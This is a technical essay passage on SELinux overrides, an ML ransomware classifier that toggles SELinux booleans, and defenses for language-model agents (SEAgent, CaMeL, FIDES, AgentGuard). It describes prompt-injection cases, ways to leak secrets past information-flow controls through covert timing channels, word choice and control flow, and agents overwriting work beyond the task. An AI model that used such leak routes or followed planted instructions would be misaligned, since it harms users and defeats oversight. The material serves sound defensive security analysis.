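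Attackers can also exploit expiring permits by slowing the classifier down. The ransomware prototype uses considerable processing power and memory during bursts of file activity, which any program can produce. If the classifier is overloaded, its approvals arrive too late and every program that depends on them loses access, whereas with a block flag it would block too late.

### Emergency overrides

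People who can't use their machines look for a way around the default, and the system often provides one. Red Hat's *System causes panic at boot time with SELinux messages* reproduces the error message from a machine that failed to load its policy in enforcing mode. The machine halts, and the message includes instructions for turning SELinux off by adding `selinux=0` to the kernel's startup options. On a SUSE mailing list in 2021, a tester whose new installation froze in the same way described removing the SELinux options from the startup menu.

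The overrides differ in how much protection they remove:

- `selinux=0` keeps the kernel from loading any part of SELinux, so it enforces nothing, logs nothing and labels nothing.
- `enforcing=0` starts the machine in permissive mode, which keeps the log and the labels but blocks nothing.
- A permissive domain removes SELinux's restrictions from one domain and leaves the others confined.

After the first policy has loaded, a running system can no longer disable SELinux, according to Ubuntu's *security_load_policy*. An administrator can still switch it to permissive mode.

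Damage done in permissive mode can persist after enforcing mode returns. Suppose an administrator switches to permissive mode for ten minutes to fix a fault. During that time, the photo organizer relabels Joe's private login key as a photo. It runs as Joe, who owns the file, so ordinary Linux permissions don't prevent this. When enforcing mode returns, the rules let `photo_t` read the key until somebody corrects the label. Anyone who uses permissive mode while an untrusted program is running should stop that program first, or relabel the files afterward.

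An attacker can also provoke denials to get the policy overridden. If the photo organizer can't get past the policy, it may only need to cause enough interruptions that Joe's administrator makes `photo_t` permissive. Coding agents have a similar weakness if they respond to repeated denials by asking a tired user to decide.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a store's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. An SELinux override could work the same way. It would apply to one domain, and only an administrator at the machine could start it, never the classifier or any program it supervises. It would also expire, for example by having a watchdog restore enforcing mode after ten minutes. A change made with Red Hat's `setenforce` command normally lasts until the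 next restart, which on a server may be months away. For the most sensitive domains, two people could be required to approve the override, under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, as a bank requires two keys for a safe-deposit box.

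## A ransomware classifier that switches SELinux rules

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. SELinux can't distinguish this encryption from ordinary editing, because both write to files of the same type. Begovic and colleagues built a prototype that tries to tell the two apart. Its two detectors use the kernel activity a program causes to estimate whether the program is encrypting, and each can flip an SELinux boolean that withdraws write access.

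### Detecting encryption from kernel activity

One common way to detect ransomware is to check whether the data it writes looks random, as encrypted data does. Compressed data looks random too, so this check causes many false denies. In *Exploiting ftrace's function_graph Tracer Features for Machine Learning*, Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi (2025) instead used ftrace, a tracing tool built into Linux, to record which kernel functions ran, what called them, and how long each call took. They traced scripts that either encrypted files or only read and wrote them, using 39,939 files and kernel versions from 4.11 to 6.2. A classifier trained on the traces was right 99.28% of the time.

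The prototype describes a process's activity with 36 numerical features. Seven measure its use of the processor, memory and disk. Two describe the shape of the graph of function calls, such as how often a function lies on the path between others. The remaining 27 count calls to particular kernel functions.

None of those 27 functions encrypts anything. Ransomware normally encrypts in its own code, outside the kernel, so the trace contains only side effects, such as freed memory, released locks and file-change notifications. An attacker might be able to alter the timing and pattern of these calls and still encrypt the files. Begovic and colleagues list resistance to such changes as future work.

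Both detectors use these features. The first is an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees to estimate the probability of encryption. The second is a single shallow decision tree, which a person can read as a set of rules. In the published overhead measurements, this tree has at most two levels, so it can test no more than three of the 36 features. An earlier version did badly on slow encryption. It could choose from only two features, the memory in use and how often the kernel released a file lock.

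Before training, Begovic and colleagues removed the 5% of traces farthest from the center of the data. This reduces noise, but an attacker's program may produce that kind of unusual trace.

### Two booleans and a whitelist

The policy confines the programs under supervision to a domain called `encryption_t`. In the rule notation used earlier, its central rule is equivalent to:

```
if (!rule_block && !ml_block) {
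    allow encryption_t user_home_t : file { write append };
}
```

The type `user_home_t` marks files in users' home directories. Both booleans start off, so programs in the domain can write. The shallow tree turns on `rule_block` when it detects encryption, and the XGBoost model turns on `ml_block` when its probability reaches the threshold. Turning on either boolean withdraws the two permissions but still allows reading.

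The design uses the risk formula from the first section, $R = P_{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot I$, which multiplies the probability of encryption by a weight for the harm it would do.

Access stays open if $R$ is below a threshold $\tau$, or equivalently if $P_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is below $\tau / I$. With $\tau = 0.5$, a weight of 4 makes the system block at a probability of 0.125. With a weight of 0.4, it never blocks, because $R$ can't exceed 0.4. An administrator who sets low weights for unimportant folders could therefore switch off their protection by accident. The prototype's XGBoost detector compares the probability itself with the threshold, as if every weight were 1, so its results don't show how well the weights would work.

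A whitelist exempts approved combinations of user, program and path. In the tests, one user could encrypt with the OpenSSL tool inside the home directory, and a second user could not encrypt anywhere. The XGBoost model gave the approved OpenSSL run a probability of 0.94 and real ransomware 0.98 or 0.99. The scores are close because the model detects encryption regardless of who runs it, so the whitelist has to separate legitimate encryption from harmful encryption.

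This affects what the error rates mean. When the first user encrypted documents with GnuPG, another standard tool, the prototype blocked it. Begovic and colleagues count the block as correct because GnuPG was not on the whitelist, but the user might well call it a false deny.

The whitelist also gives an attacker an opening, because OpenSSL's approved path contains the user's own documents, which ransomware targets. Begovic and colleagues argue that hijacking OpenSSL would gain an attacker little because the prototype blocks it outside that path, but this doesn't protect the documents inside it. Brodzik, Malec-Kruszyński and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Detection Using Machine Learning in the Linux Kernel*, assume an attacker who has taken over a user's account and can run a script of ordinary administrative tools. Such an attacker could exploit this opening.

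SELinux can't enforce a path limit directly either. *Configuring the SELinux Policy* (Smalley, 2002) explains that SELinux controls access by label, and that a separate configuration uses pathnames only to give files their first labels. To let OpenSSL write in the home directory but not in a shared folder, the administrator has to give them different types. The published sketch of the policy declares groups for whitelisted users and programs, but none of its rules uses them. If the detectors instead apply the whitelist by leaving the booleans off for an approved combination, that part of the protection depends on the detectors and SELinux doesn't guarantee it.

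### What the design assumes

Begovic and colleagues assume an attacker who can run any program as an ordinary user. They also assume that SELinux is in enforcing mode, that the kernel is sound, and that the attacker can't load rules, relabel protected files or set booleans.

The ransomware must also run in `encryption_t`, because the booleans have no effect on any other domain. In the tests, Begovic and colleagues put each program there themselves. They propose using domain transitions to do this on a working machine for programs that start from untrusted places such as a downloads folder.

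Such transitions can miss scripts. Suppose Joe downloads a Python photo organizer and runs it with `python3 organizer.py`. Linux loads the Python interpreter, whose file has an ordinary system type. No transition for the downloads folder applies, so the script runs in Joe's usual domain, where the detectors can't block it. The administrator could prevent this by putting Joe's whole session in `encryption_t`, but then everything Joe runs would depend on the detectors.

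The detectors need the `setbool` permission, which isn't limited to particular booleans. An attacker who took over a detector could flip any boolean on the machine unless the administrator also restricts which boolean files the detectors can write to. It would be safer to give the permission to a short, separate program that can set only these two booleans.

### Test results

Begovic and colleagues summarize accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of encryption a detector catches) with precision (the share of its blocks that are correct). A perfect detector scores 1.

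| | Shallow tree | XGBoost | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Median time to block | 16 ms | 28 ms | 17 ms |
| False denies on harmless programs | 0.5–1% | 1–2% | between 1% and 3% |

The last figure is calculated from the other two. The pair blocks whenever either detector does, so its false deny rate is at least the higher of the detectors' individual rates and at most their sum.

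Most false denies came from programs that touch many files in quick succession, including the archiving tool tar, the backup tool rsync and software builds, all of which are routine on many machines. If a machine runs 1,000 harmless programs for every one that encrypts files without approval, a false deny rate of 1–2% produces 10 to 20 wrong blocks for each correct one. Only about 5% to 9% of blocks would then be correct, compared with 97% in the tests.

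The prototype also blocked live samples from three families of Linux ransomware. XGBoost reacted after 24 to 28 milliseconds, when the ransomware had written 15 to 20 KB. The shallow tree reacted after 11 to 14 milliseconds, when the ransomware had written 10 to 13 KB. Three families is a small sample, and Begovic and colleagues withheld the families' names for security reasons, so nobody else can judge how typical they are.

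They describe this as a test on unfamiliar attacks, because the model had learned only from ordinary encryption tools and scripts. Elsewhere they write that a few of the dataset's traces came from known ransomware. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since 80% of the dataset went into training. The kernel version was certainly new to the model, because the test machine ran 6.14 and the training data stopped at 6.2. Kernel developers can rename or remove internal functions in any release, so an administrator would still have to retest the detectors after each upgrade.

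The detectors used 31 to 35 GiB of the machine's 64 GiB of memory and often drove the processor to nearly 100% when programs used many files. SELinux accounts for very little of this load. Applying the tree's rules takes about 2 microseconds of the 15-millisecond total, and almost all the rest is spent collecting the trace and turning it into features. Begovic and colleagues attribute the load to unoptimized research code and expect a version inside the kernel to use far fewer resources.

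### When both detectors miss

Suppose the photo organizer is ransomware, runs in `encryption_t`, and gets past both detectors. It can then write to every file of type `user_home_t` that Joe is allowed to change, which probably includes most of his documents. It still can't write to `/etc/shadow`, because no setting of the booleans permits that.

The administrator can limit this loss in advance by giving Joe's tax records a type that `encryption_t` may never write to. The records then survive even if the detector misses the ransomware, crashes or sends no output. In either of the last two cases, this block-flag design usually allows writes.

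Restarting the machine also allows writes again. The prototype's example command changes only a boolean's current value, and Walsh writes in *booleans(8)* that a change lasts across restarts only if the administrator adds another option. After a restart both booleans are off again, so ransomware that starts with the machine can write until the detectors have started and classified it.

A detector can also keep running with incomplete evidence. Begovic and colleagues explain that ftrace keeps its records in a buffer of fixed size. Once the buffer is full, it either overwrites old records or drops new ones, depending on how the administrator configured it. A program that causes a lot of kernel activity might push out the records of its own encryption. The detector would then return a low probability, and nothing would indicate that part of the trace was missing.

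Ransomware may also be able to get around a correct verdict. The booleans control `write` and `append`, but SELinux has separate permissions for creating, renaming and deleting files. The published sketch gives `encryption_t` none of these. An administrator would probably have to add them, because many ordinary programs save a document by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. The prototype keeps temporary files writable during a block, so if renaming and deleting also stay allowed, ransomware can write an encrypted copy to a temporary file and delete the original. Those permissions should depend on the same two booleans.

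### One boolean, every process in the domain

When `ml_block` is turned on, every process in `encryption_t` loses write access to the files, not only the one that triggered the block. Begovic and colleagues describe the booleans as controlling writes for the domain. Debian's *Conditional Statements* shows that a boolean decides whether a group of rules is in force, and an `allow` rule can't specify a process number, so the booleans can't single out one process. Smalley adds that type enforcement treats all processes in the same domain identically.

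The tests couldn't show how this affects other programs. In each run, Begovic and colleagues attached both detectors to one newly started program, so the process and the domain were practically the same. On a working machine, many programs could share the domain, and one false deny would stop them all. If 50 harmless programs each had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false deny, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. At 2% each, it would be about 64%.

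A block would also affect whitelisted programs. The sketch contains no separate rule that would let OpenSSL continue if ransomware triggered a block while a user was encrypting a document with it.

Sharing a boolean can also cause false permits. Suppose one copy of the detector, attached to the ransomware, correctly flags it and turns `ml_block` on. Another copy, attached to a text editor, classifies the editor as benign and turns `ml_block` off, so the ransomware can write again. To prevent this, the program that sets the boolean would have to record which processes have triggered a block and keep the boolean on until none of them is still running.

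Instead of giving each program its own domain and boolean, the system could use the shared boolean to block the whole domain briefly, end the process that the detector has flagged, and then restore the other programs' access. A false deny would still kill a harmless program, but it wouldn't leave the rest unable to save.

### Damage before the block takes effect

SELinux can block further writes but can't undo earlier ones, so whatever the ransomware encrypts before the boolean changes is lost unless the user has a backup. Many files are small, and ransomware can ruin a large file by encrypting only its beginning. If it encrypts 4 KB of each file, it can damage five files by encrypting 20 KB in total.

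The 10 to 20 KB in the tests also depends on how fast the ransomware wrote. Dividing the data by the time gives a speed of at most about 1.1 MB per second, on a machine whose drive can write 4 GB per second. At 100 MB per second, ransomware would encrypt 2.8 MB in the 28 milliseconds the XGBoost model needed.

Slow ransomware can do more damage than the live samples did, because the evidence against it builds up gradually. Begovic and colleagues simulated four slow or unusual encryptors and measured how long the shallow tree took to block them. For the two that pause between writes, the pauses set an upper limit on the data lost:

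| Simulated ransomware | First block | Data written by then |
|---|---|---|
| writes 4 KB, then pauses for 16 ms | 1.6 s | up to 400 KB |
| writes 16 KB, then pauses for 32 ms | 2.4 s | up to 1,200 KB |
| encrypts only a few files | 3.1 s | not reported |
| encrypts through mapped memory | 2.9 s | not reported |

At a threshold of 0.80, the older two-feature tree blocked none of the four encryptors within ten seconds. It scored them between 0.58 and 0.71, so at 0.50, the default for the XGBoost model, it would have blocked them all. But it would also have blocked two harmless programs, which it scored at 0.79 and 0.82. The newer tree scored those two below 0.10 and the four encryptors above 0.80, so the additional features help to tell them apart.

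A change to the boolean takes effect immediately, according to Gentoo Wiki's *Using SELinux booleans*. It also applies to files that a program already has open, because SELinux checks permissions again when the program reads or writes (Smalley 2001, *Support for Policy Changes*). A later kernel patch, which Smalley approved, skips the repeated check only if neither the labels nor the policy has changed since the program opened the file.

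Mapped files are the exception, because in 2001 SELinux had no mechanism for withdrawing access to mapped pages after a policy change. The 2.9 seconds for the fourth program in the table is therefore the time until the first block, and the program may have continued encrypting after that.

### The choice of threshold

Begovic and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.50 for the XGBoost model with a utility score:

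$$U = 10 \cdot TP - 50 \cdot FN - FP$$

$TP$ is the number of encryption attempts the detector blocked, $FN$ is the number it missed (false permits), and $FP$ is the number of harmless cases it blocked (false denies). A miss counts 50 times as much as a false deny because lost data may be impossible to recover.

The reported utilities don't follow from this formula. With precision $p$ and recall $r$, the utility for each encrypting case is

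$$10r - 50(1 - r) - \frac{r(1 - p)}{p}$$

Inserting the published precision and recall gives the last column:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Reported utility | Calculated utility per encrypting case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1,920 | 9.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1,950 | 8.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1,680 | 4.0 |

The best threshold by this calculation is 0.30, because the classifier misses a third as much encryption there as at 0.50. Rounding in the published figures can't reverse the order. A different number of test cases can't explain the reported totals either, since they would require about 205 encrypting cases at the first threshold, 239 at the second and 421 at the third. Begovic and colleagues also say that their conclusions hold if the penalty for a miss is anywhere from 20 to 100 units, but 0.30 is the best threshold throughout that range.

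A threshold of 0.50 could still be the better choice on a working machine. For each encrypting case, lowering it to 0.30 gains 1.2 units through better detection and adds about 0.022 false denies. If each false deny counts as one unit, the added denies would outweigh the gain once the ratio of harmless activity to encryption exceeded about 54 times the ratio in the tests, as it probably does on most machines. An administrator would have to measure that ratio locally, and count a false deny as more than one unit if it stops a whole domain.

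### Comparison with other defenses

Brodzik and colleagues ran their classifiers inside the kernel using eBPF, which lets the kernel run small programs after checking that they are safe. The classifiers' features are counts of file operations and two measures of how random the written data looks. A decision tree reached an F1 score of 0.998 and took 115 nanoseconds per event on average. A neural network with 113 parameters reached 0.974 and took 220 nanoseconds. The decision tree took 818 nanoseconds as an ordinary C program outside the kernel and about 167,000 in Python.

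These times are far shorter than the SELinux prototype's 28 milliseconds, but they cover only how long Brodzik and colleagues' classifier takes to process one event. Begovic and colleagues timed everything from the first attempt to write until SELinux withdrew access, including the collection of evidence. Their closest comparable figure is the 2 microseconds for applying the tree's rules. Brodzik and colleagues describe how a system could block a process, a user account or a path after detection, but they measured only classification and speed, so their results don't show how much data ransomware would encrypt before it was blocked.

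The F1 scores aren't comparable either. Brodzik and colleagues used named ransomware from a public database, including Royal, Conti and Black Basta, and had to separate it from a single kind of simulated network traffic. They recommend tests with more varied traffic.

Their approach does suggest a way to reduce the SELinux prototype's overhead. Begovic and colleagues consider both eBPF and a dedicated kernel module. The module would run with the kernel's full privileges, so a bug in its trace-processing code could let an attacker disable SELinux. The kernel's checks on eBPF programs reduce that danger but limit how complex a classifier can be. Brodzik and colleagues had to replace all decimal arithmetic with whole-number calculations.

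Begovic and colleagues name three baselines for their prototype: the eBPF detector, a classifier that runs programs in an isolated virtual machine, and a strict hand-written SELinux policy with no classifier. They acknowledge that the data, machines and measurements differ too much to rank the designs numerically, so they compare them only in general terms.

The strict policy would have been the most informative baseline, because without it the tests can't show how much of the protection required a classifier. A policy that let only a few named programs write to Joe's documents would stop an unknown program at its first write, with no data lost and no detector running. It would also block every new program Joe installed from writing to them until somebody added a rule for it, and it wouldn't stop ransomware that took over one of the named programs.

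## Harmful actions that the policy permits

When the policy is perfectly enforced, the remaining risk comes from the harmful requests it permits, $P \setminus G$. Only the classifier can stop these requests. For the photo organizer, the only such request was `scramble`. A coding agent needs much broader permissions to be useful, so its policy permits more harmful requests.

### Three permissions with harmful uses

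Suppose Joe's company runs its coding agent in the domain `agent_t`. The policy lets the agent write source files, connect to the site that hosts the company's code, and send messages to the team.

| What SELinux permits | Useful version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| write to a file of type `source_t` | undo the agent's own changes | overwrite a colleague's work |
| connect to the code-hosting site | upload to a private repository | upload to a public repository |
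| send a message | report that the tests passed | report it in a way that reveals a password |

A permitted write can cause harm even without an attacker. Suppose Joe asks the agent to undo its changes to the login page, and it restores the whole folder to yesterday's version. This erases a day's work by his colleague Ana, whose files are in the same folder. The kernel allows the restore because it checks only whether `agent_t` may write to `source_t`.

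Both repositories in the upload are on the same site, at the same address and port. The connection is encrypted, so the kernel can't read the repository's name. It can check whether the agent may connect and send data, but not which repository will receive the data.

The message could contain the password openly or encoded in its choice of words. The agent could also send several harmless messages and encode the password in the time between them.

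A policy can separate two requests only if they differ in something it inspects. Write $k(r)$ for what the enforcement layer inspects about a request $r$. In SELinux, $k(r)$ is the combination of domain, type, class and permission. For a useful request $g$ and a harmful request $h$,

$$k(g) = k(h) \;\Rightarrow\; (g \in P \iff h \in P)$$

If two requests differ only in purpose, SELinux permits both or denies both, however carefully the administrator writes the rules, because purpose is not part of $k$. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that deleting a file is safe when the user has named it but risky when nobody asked for the deletion. The kernel cannot distinguish these cases because it has no record of what the user asked for.

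Finer types help when the administrator can tell harmful actions from harmless ones in advance. In the Stanford slides' example, an invoice's type records how far it has moved through a company's checks. A clerk records the invoice, a purchasing officer confirms that the goods arrived, and a supervisor approves payment. Rules about types can then enforce all the steps. Joe's administrator could similarly give finished releases a type that the agent can't write to. But whether the agent should overwrite a particular source file depends on what Joe asked for a few minutes ago.

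The administrator can still limit the damage. A backup service in its own domain could copy the source files every ten minutes to a type that `agent_t` can't change, so a wrong write would destroy at most ten minutes of work. For uploads, the company could give the agent a login key that works only for the private repository. The hosting site checks the repository's name, so it would refuse the public upload. Neither measure would stop the agent from putting a password in a message.

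### The confinement problem

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson named the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data while ensuring that it can't pass the data to anyone else. Solving it takes more than blocking the obvious routes.

The Stanford slides use antivirus software as an example. A scanner must read all of a user's files, and a separate update program fetches new virus signatures from the internet. If the scanner is malicious and the administrator takes away its network access, it can still give the user's data to the update program, which sends it out. If the administrator blocks messages between the two programs, the scanner can leave the data in a shared temporary folder. If the administrator closes that folder, the scanner can lock certain parts of the virus database, and the update program can read the pattern of locks as ones and zeros.

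A covert channel is a route, like these locks, that nobody intended for communication. Some use only timing. One program keeps the processor busy to send a 0 and sleeps to send a 1, while another program measures how fast its own work runs. Even a slow channel can leak a small secret. At 10 bits per second, sending a 256-bit key takes about 26 seconds.

SELinux can close many channels that use files or messages, but it has no label for processor time. Covert channels exist because programs share resources. According to the slides, one can generally only hope to limit the speed of these channels. Removing them entirely could require two separate computers.

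### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control stops more direct leaks by attaching labels to data as well as to files and processes. Anything a program computes from labeled data inherits that data's restrictions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read each piece of data.

Suppose Joe and Ana may read a secret salary file, and Ana and Ben may read a project plan. The agent reads both and writes a summary. Only someone allowed to read both sources may read the summary, so its label is

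$$\{\text{Joe}, \text{Ana}\} \cap \{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}\} = \{\text{Ana}\}$$

When the agent tries to send the summary to Ben, the system compares the recipient with the label and denies the message. It would allow the same message to Ana, or a summary of the plan alone to Ben. The system can distinguish two requests by where their text came from, even when the sender, tool and recipient are identical.

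The restriction also applies when data passes through other programs. If the agent saves the summary and another program reads it, that program can't send it to Ben either. This solves much of the antivirus problem, because a program that has read the user's files can't write to the network, whatever its code does.

Labels accumulate, so after reading one secret file, an agent may be unable to send anything in public, even a message unrelated to the file. Someone therefore needs the authority to remove labels, and that person can make mistakes. The slides mention people who covered secrets in a PDF with black bars but left the text selectable.

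Data can also leak through a program's decisions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, showed that a trick known since the 1970s works against CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defense for language-model agents. In simplified form, the program is:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > limit: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

If the secret balance is above the limit, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. CaMeL therefore allows the email. If the balance is below the limit, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is above the limit from whether the email arrives. A system that labels variables only when the program assigns them can't mark `rich` as secret when the program skips the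 assignment.

### Rules for tool calls

Many researchers reply that a policy for agents should govern tool calls and data instead of system calls. The policy could then inspect the tool's name, its arguments and where those arguments came from. If the agent can upload code only through a tool that takes the repository's name as an argument, a rule can permit the private repository and deny the public one. This solves the upload case unless the agent can also run commands that open their own connections. Labels on the password file can stop the agent from copying the password into a message. But Ana's work is still at risk, because the arguments of a write show which file the agent is changing, not the one Joe meant.

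In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted mandatory access control to tool calls. Their system, SEAgent, keeps a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases in the current request, with arrows showing how information passes between them. Before each tool call, it checks the paths in the graph against its rules.

The rules refer to fixed labels. Each tool has five, which record:

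- whether it acts on something local, external or physical;
- whether it reads, writes or executes;
- how sensitive the action is;
- whether its output is trustworthy;
- whether its output is personal.

Agents have a label for trustworthiness, and databases have labels for trustworthiness and privacy. A rule can allow a call, deny it or ask the user.

Ji and colleagues tested four rules, all of which deny calls. One blocks any path from untrusted external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool. The other two prevent unverified databases and unverified agents from triggering any tool above low sensitivity.

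Suppose a text message contains an instruction to uninstall Slack. The agent that reads messages passes the instruction to the agent that manages settings, which tries to call the uninstall tool. A check on the last call alone would find a trusted agent using its own tool. SEAgent's graph also shows that the request came through the message-reading agent, so SEAgent blocks it.

Unlike SELinux, SEAgent permits any call that no rule matches, so it can permit harmful actions that the rule writers didn't foresee. When a rule requires the user's approval, the user can choose to always allow the same pattern, which adds a permanent exception that takes priority over more general rules.

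### SEAgent's test results

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, 7% to 80% of attacks on an undefended agent succeeded, depending on the type of attack. On AgentDojo, 39.14% succeeded. SEAgent reduced the success rate to 0% on both. For attacks from an untrusted agent, Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark and worked through a single case, in which a malicious search agent tells another agent to unlock the front door.

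Ji and colleagues measured how often SEAgent wrongly blocked ordinary tasks from API-Bank, after rewriting each conversation as a single request. It blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% (two tasks) of those that needed three or more. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant an instruction there, and with the new label SEAgent would let that instruction trigger the same tools.

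Without its memory feature, SEAgent's share of correct tool calls was about 4 percentage points higher than the undefended agent's on tasks with one tool or at least three, and 8 points lower on tasks with two. Running times were similar. The memory feature clears the agent's context after each request and uses a model to select what to restore. With it on, 68.29% of SEAgent's calls were correct, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent. On two-tool tasks, the figures were 50.00% and 74.39%. The feature also raised token use by about a third, and one-tool tasks took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83.

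In longer conversations between several agents, the memory reduced token use by 32% on travel tasks and 39% on mortgage tasks. Checking for matching rules took only 3 to 6 milliseconds per task. But Ji and colleagues ran these multi-agent tests without labels or enforcement, so the results don't show how many useful tasks the rules would block.

The 0% attack rates also depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The model and the people agreed least about sensitivity, with a score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. For example, the model rated the sensitivity of a tool that opens web pages as low, while people rated it as moderate because the tool could open a phishing site. With the model's label, none of the four rules could have blocked a call to that tool.

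### Errors without an attacker

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the smallest set needed for the user's request. Overwriting Ana's work fits that definition. But they assume that an agent exceeds its task only in response to hostile outside input, which leaves out agents that do so by mistake.

When the agent overwrites Ana's work, the graph shows a request from Joe to the agent and a call from the agent to the file tool. The graph contains no untrusted content, database or agent, so no rule matches and SEAgent permits the write. The 0% attack rate doesn't measure how often this would happen.

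The four rules that Ji and colleagues tested can also allow the upload to a public repository. The rule about personal data covers only the email tool, so it doesn't apply if the agent reads a secret local file and uploads it. Because SEAgent's rules can inspect arguments, an administrator could add one that checks the repository's name.

SEAgent also assumes that the tools come from a trusted developer kit. Its graph records calls to a tool, but not what the tool's code does. If a code-formatting tool secretly sent each file to the tool's developer, SEAgent would record only the use of a local tool. SELinux could block the connection if the tool ran in a domain without network access, which is a good reason to keep an operating system policy underneath the rules for tool calls.

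### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short Python program that calls the tools. The other reads emails, files and other untrusted data, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies written as Python functions, which can inspect the arguments and their labels.

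The main guarantee is that untrusted data can't add a tool call to the program, though the data can still influence which existing branch runs and what data the tools receive. Garby and colleagues examined 144 pairs of a task and an attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97, the attack needed a tool call or file access that the program for the user's task wouldn't contain. In the other 47, the planned calls could be enough for the attacker, so stopping the attack depended on the policies or the models.

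A program can also contain too many branches. Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose any tool. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies turned off.

Turning the policies on reduced the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completed with GPT-5.2 from 66.7% to 37.5%. The program structure alone also lowers the completion rate. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without any policies on 112 industrial tasks shared among several agents. Its completion rate was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that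 with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens as it did without a defense.

The guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent reads job applications from a database, and a coordinating agent puts a summary of them into its instructions to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats everything in those instructions as trusted, so an instruction planted in the database made it email the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data and instructions separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the fix.

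CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they don't naturally express requirements about a whole task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the complete program before it runs. The check can require that one call always comes before another, or that the program eventually closes every ticket it opens. Schneider showed that a monitor observing a program as it runs can't enforce a requirement that something eventually happens, but CaMeLoT's checker has the whole program in advance. Joe's administrator could use such a rule to require a backup before any deletion. The agent might still delete the wrong file, but Ana could restore it from the backup.

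### What FIDES guarantees

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. It hides untrusted data in variables that the agent can pass to tools without reading. If the agent reads the data, FIDES marks the agent's context as untrusted. A policy can then block consequential actions, such as payments, and allow a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

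Costa and colleagues proved that FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning secret data can't flow directly to a place where an outsider can read it. They deliberately left out what an outsider could learn from the order of the tool calls, their timing or the size of network packets. FIDES would therefore stop the agent from copying the password into a message, but not from encoding it in the timing of its messages. They argue that covering indirect flows would be too restrictive, since it would essentially forbid any public action after the agent had read something secret.

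In FIDES, code wrapped around each tool attaches the labels. For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack would appear. A company has no list of the attacks it will face and could wrongly trust a field that an attacker can write to.

With its policies enabled, FIDES stopped every attack that violated them. Using GPT-4o, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an undefended agent. On office tasks, FIDES completed 59.0%, compared with 75.0% for the undefended agent.

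Many of these tasks can still succeed if a person approves the blocked actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared agents by how much approval they needed. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50.1%. Kolluri and colleagues then told the agent about the policies so that it could plan around them, which raised the figure to 59.1%.

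They also acknowledge that information-flow rules don't protect against a model that invents facts or misunderstands the task, so the rules can't replace human approval as a guard against those errors. Costa and colleagues saw an example of unsupported reasoning in their tests. A user asked the agent to change the bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without reading the description, which FIDES had hidden. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the agent hadn't violated any policy. But FIDES would also have permitted the change if the payment had been Joe's rent.

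### What AgentGuard guarantees

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sends each tool call to a central server before it runs. The server can apply fixed rules or refer the call to a language model or a person. Users write the rules, which can refer to the tool's arguments, the target address and earlier calls in the session.

Luo and colleagues don't prove a guarantee, and they don't report how many attacks the system stops or how many tasks fail because of it. If users send a call only to the language model, the server is just another classifier. Fixed rules could give a firm bound, but only if every call reaches the server. The client that contacts the server and enforces its decision sits between the agent and its tools, so an agent that could run its own code might bypass it. The agent also supplies its own identity, role and trust level, so a rule that relies on those values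 is only as reliable as the software that reports them.

| System | What it guarantees under its assumptions | Who supplies the labels | Banking tasks completed, policies off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | untrusted data can't add tool calls to the program | the interpreter, from each value's source | 66.7% and 37.5% (GPT-5.2) |
| FIDES | secret data can't flow directly to unauthorized readers | code around each tool | 65.0% and 52.5% (GPT-4o) |
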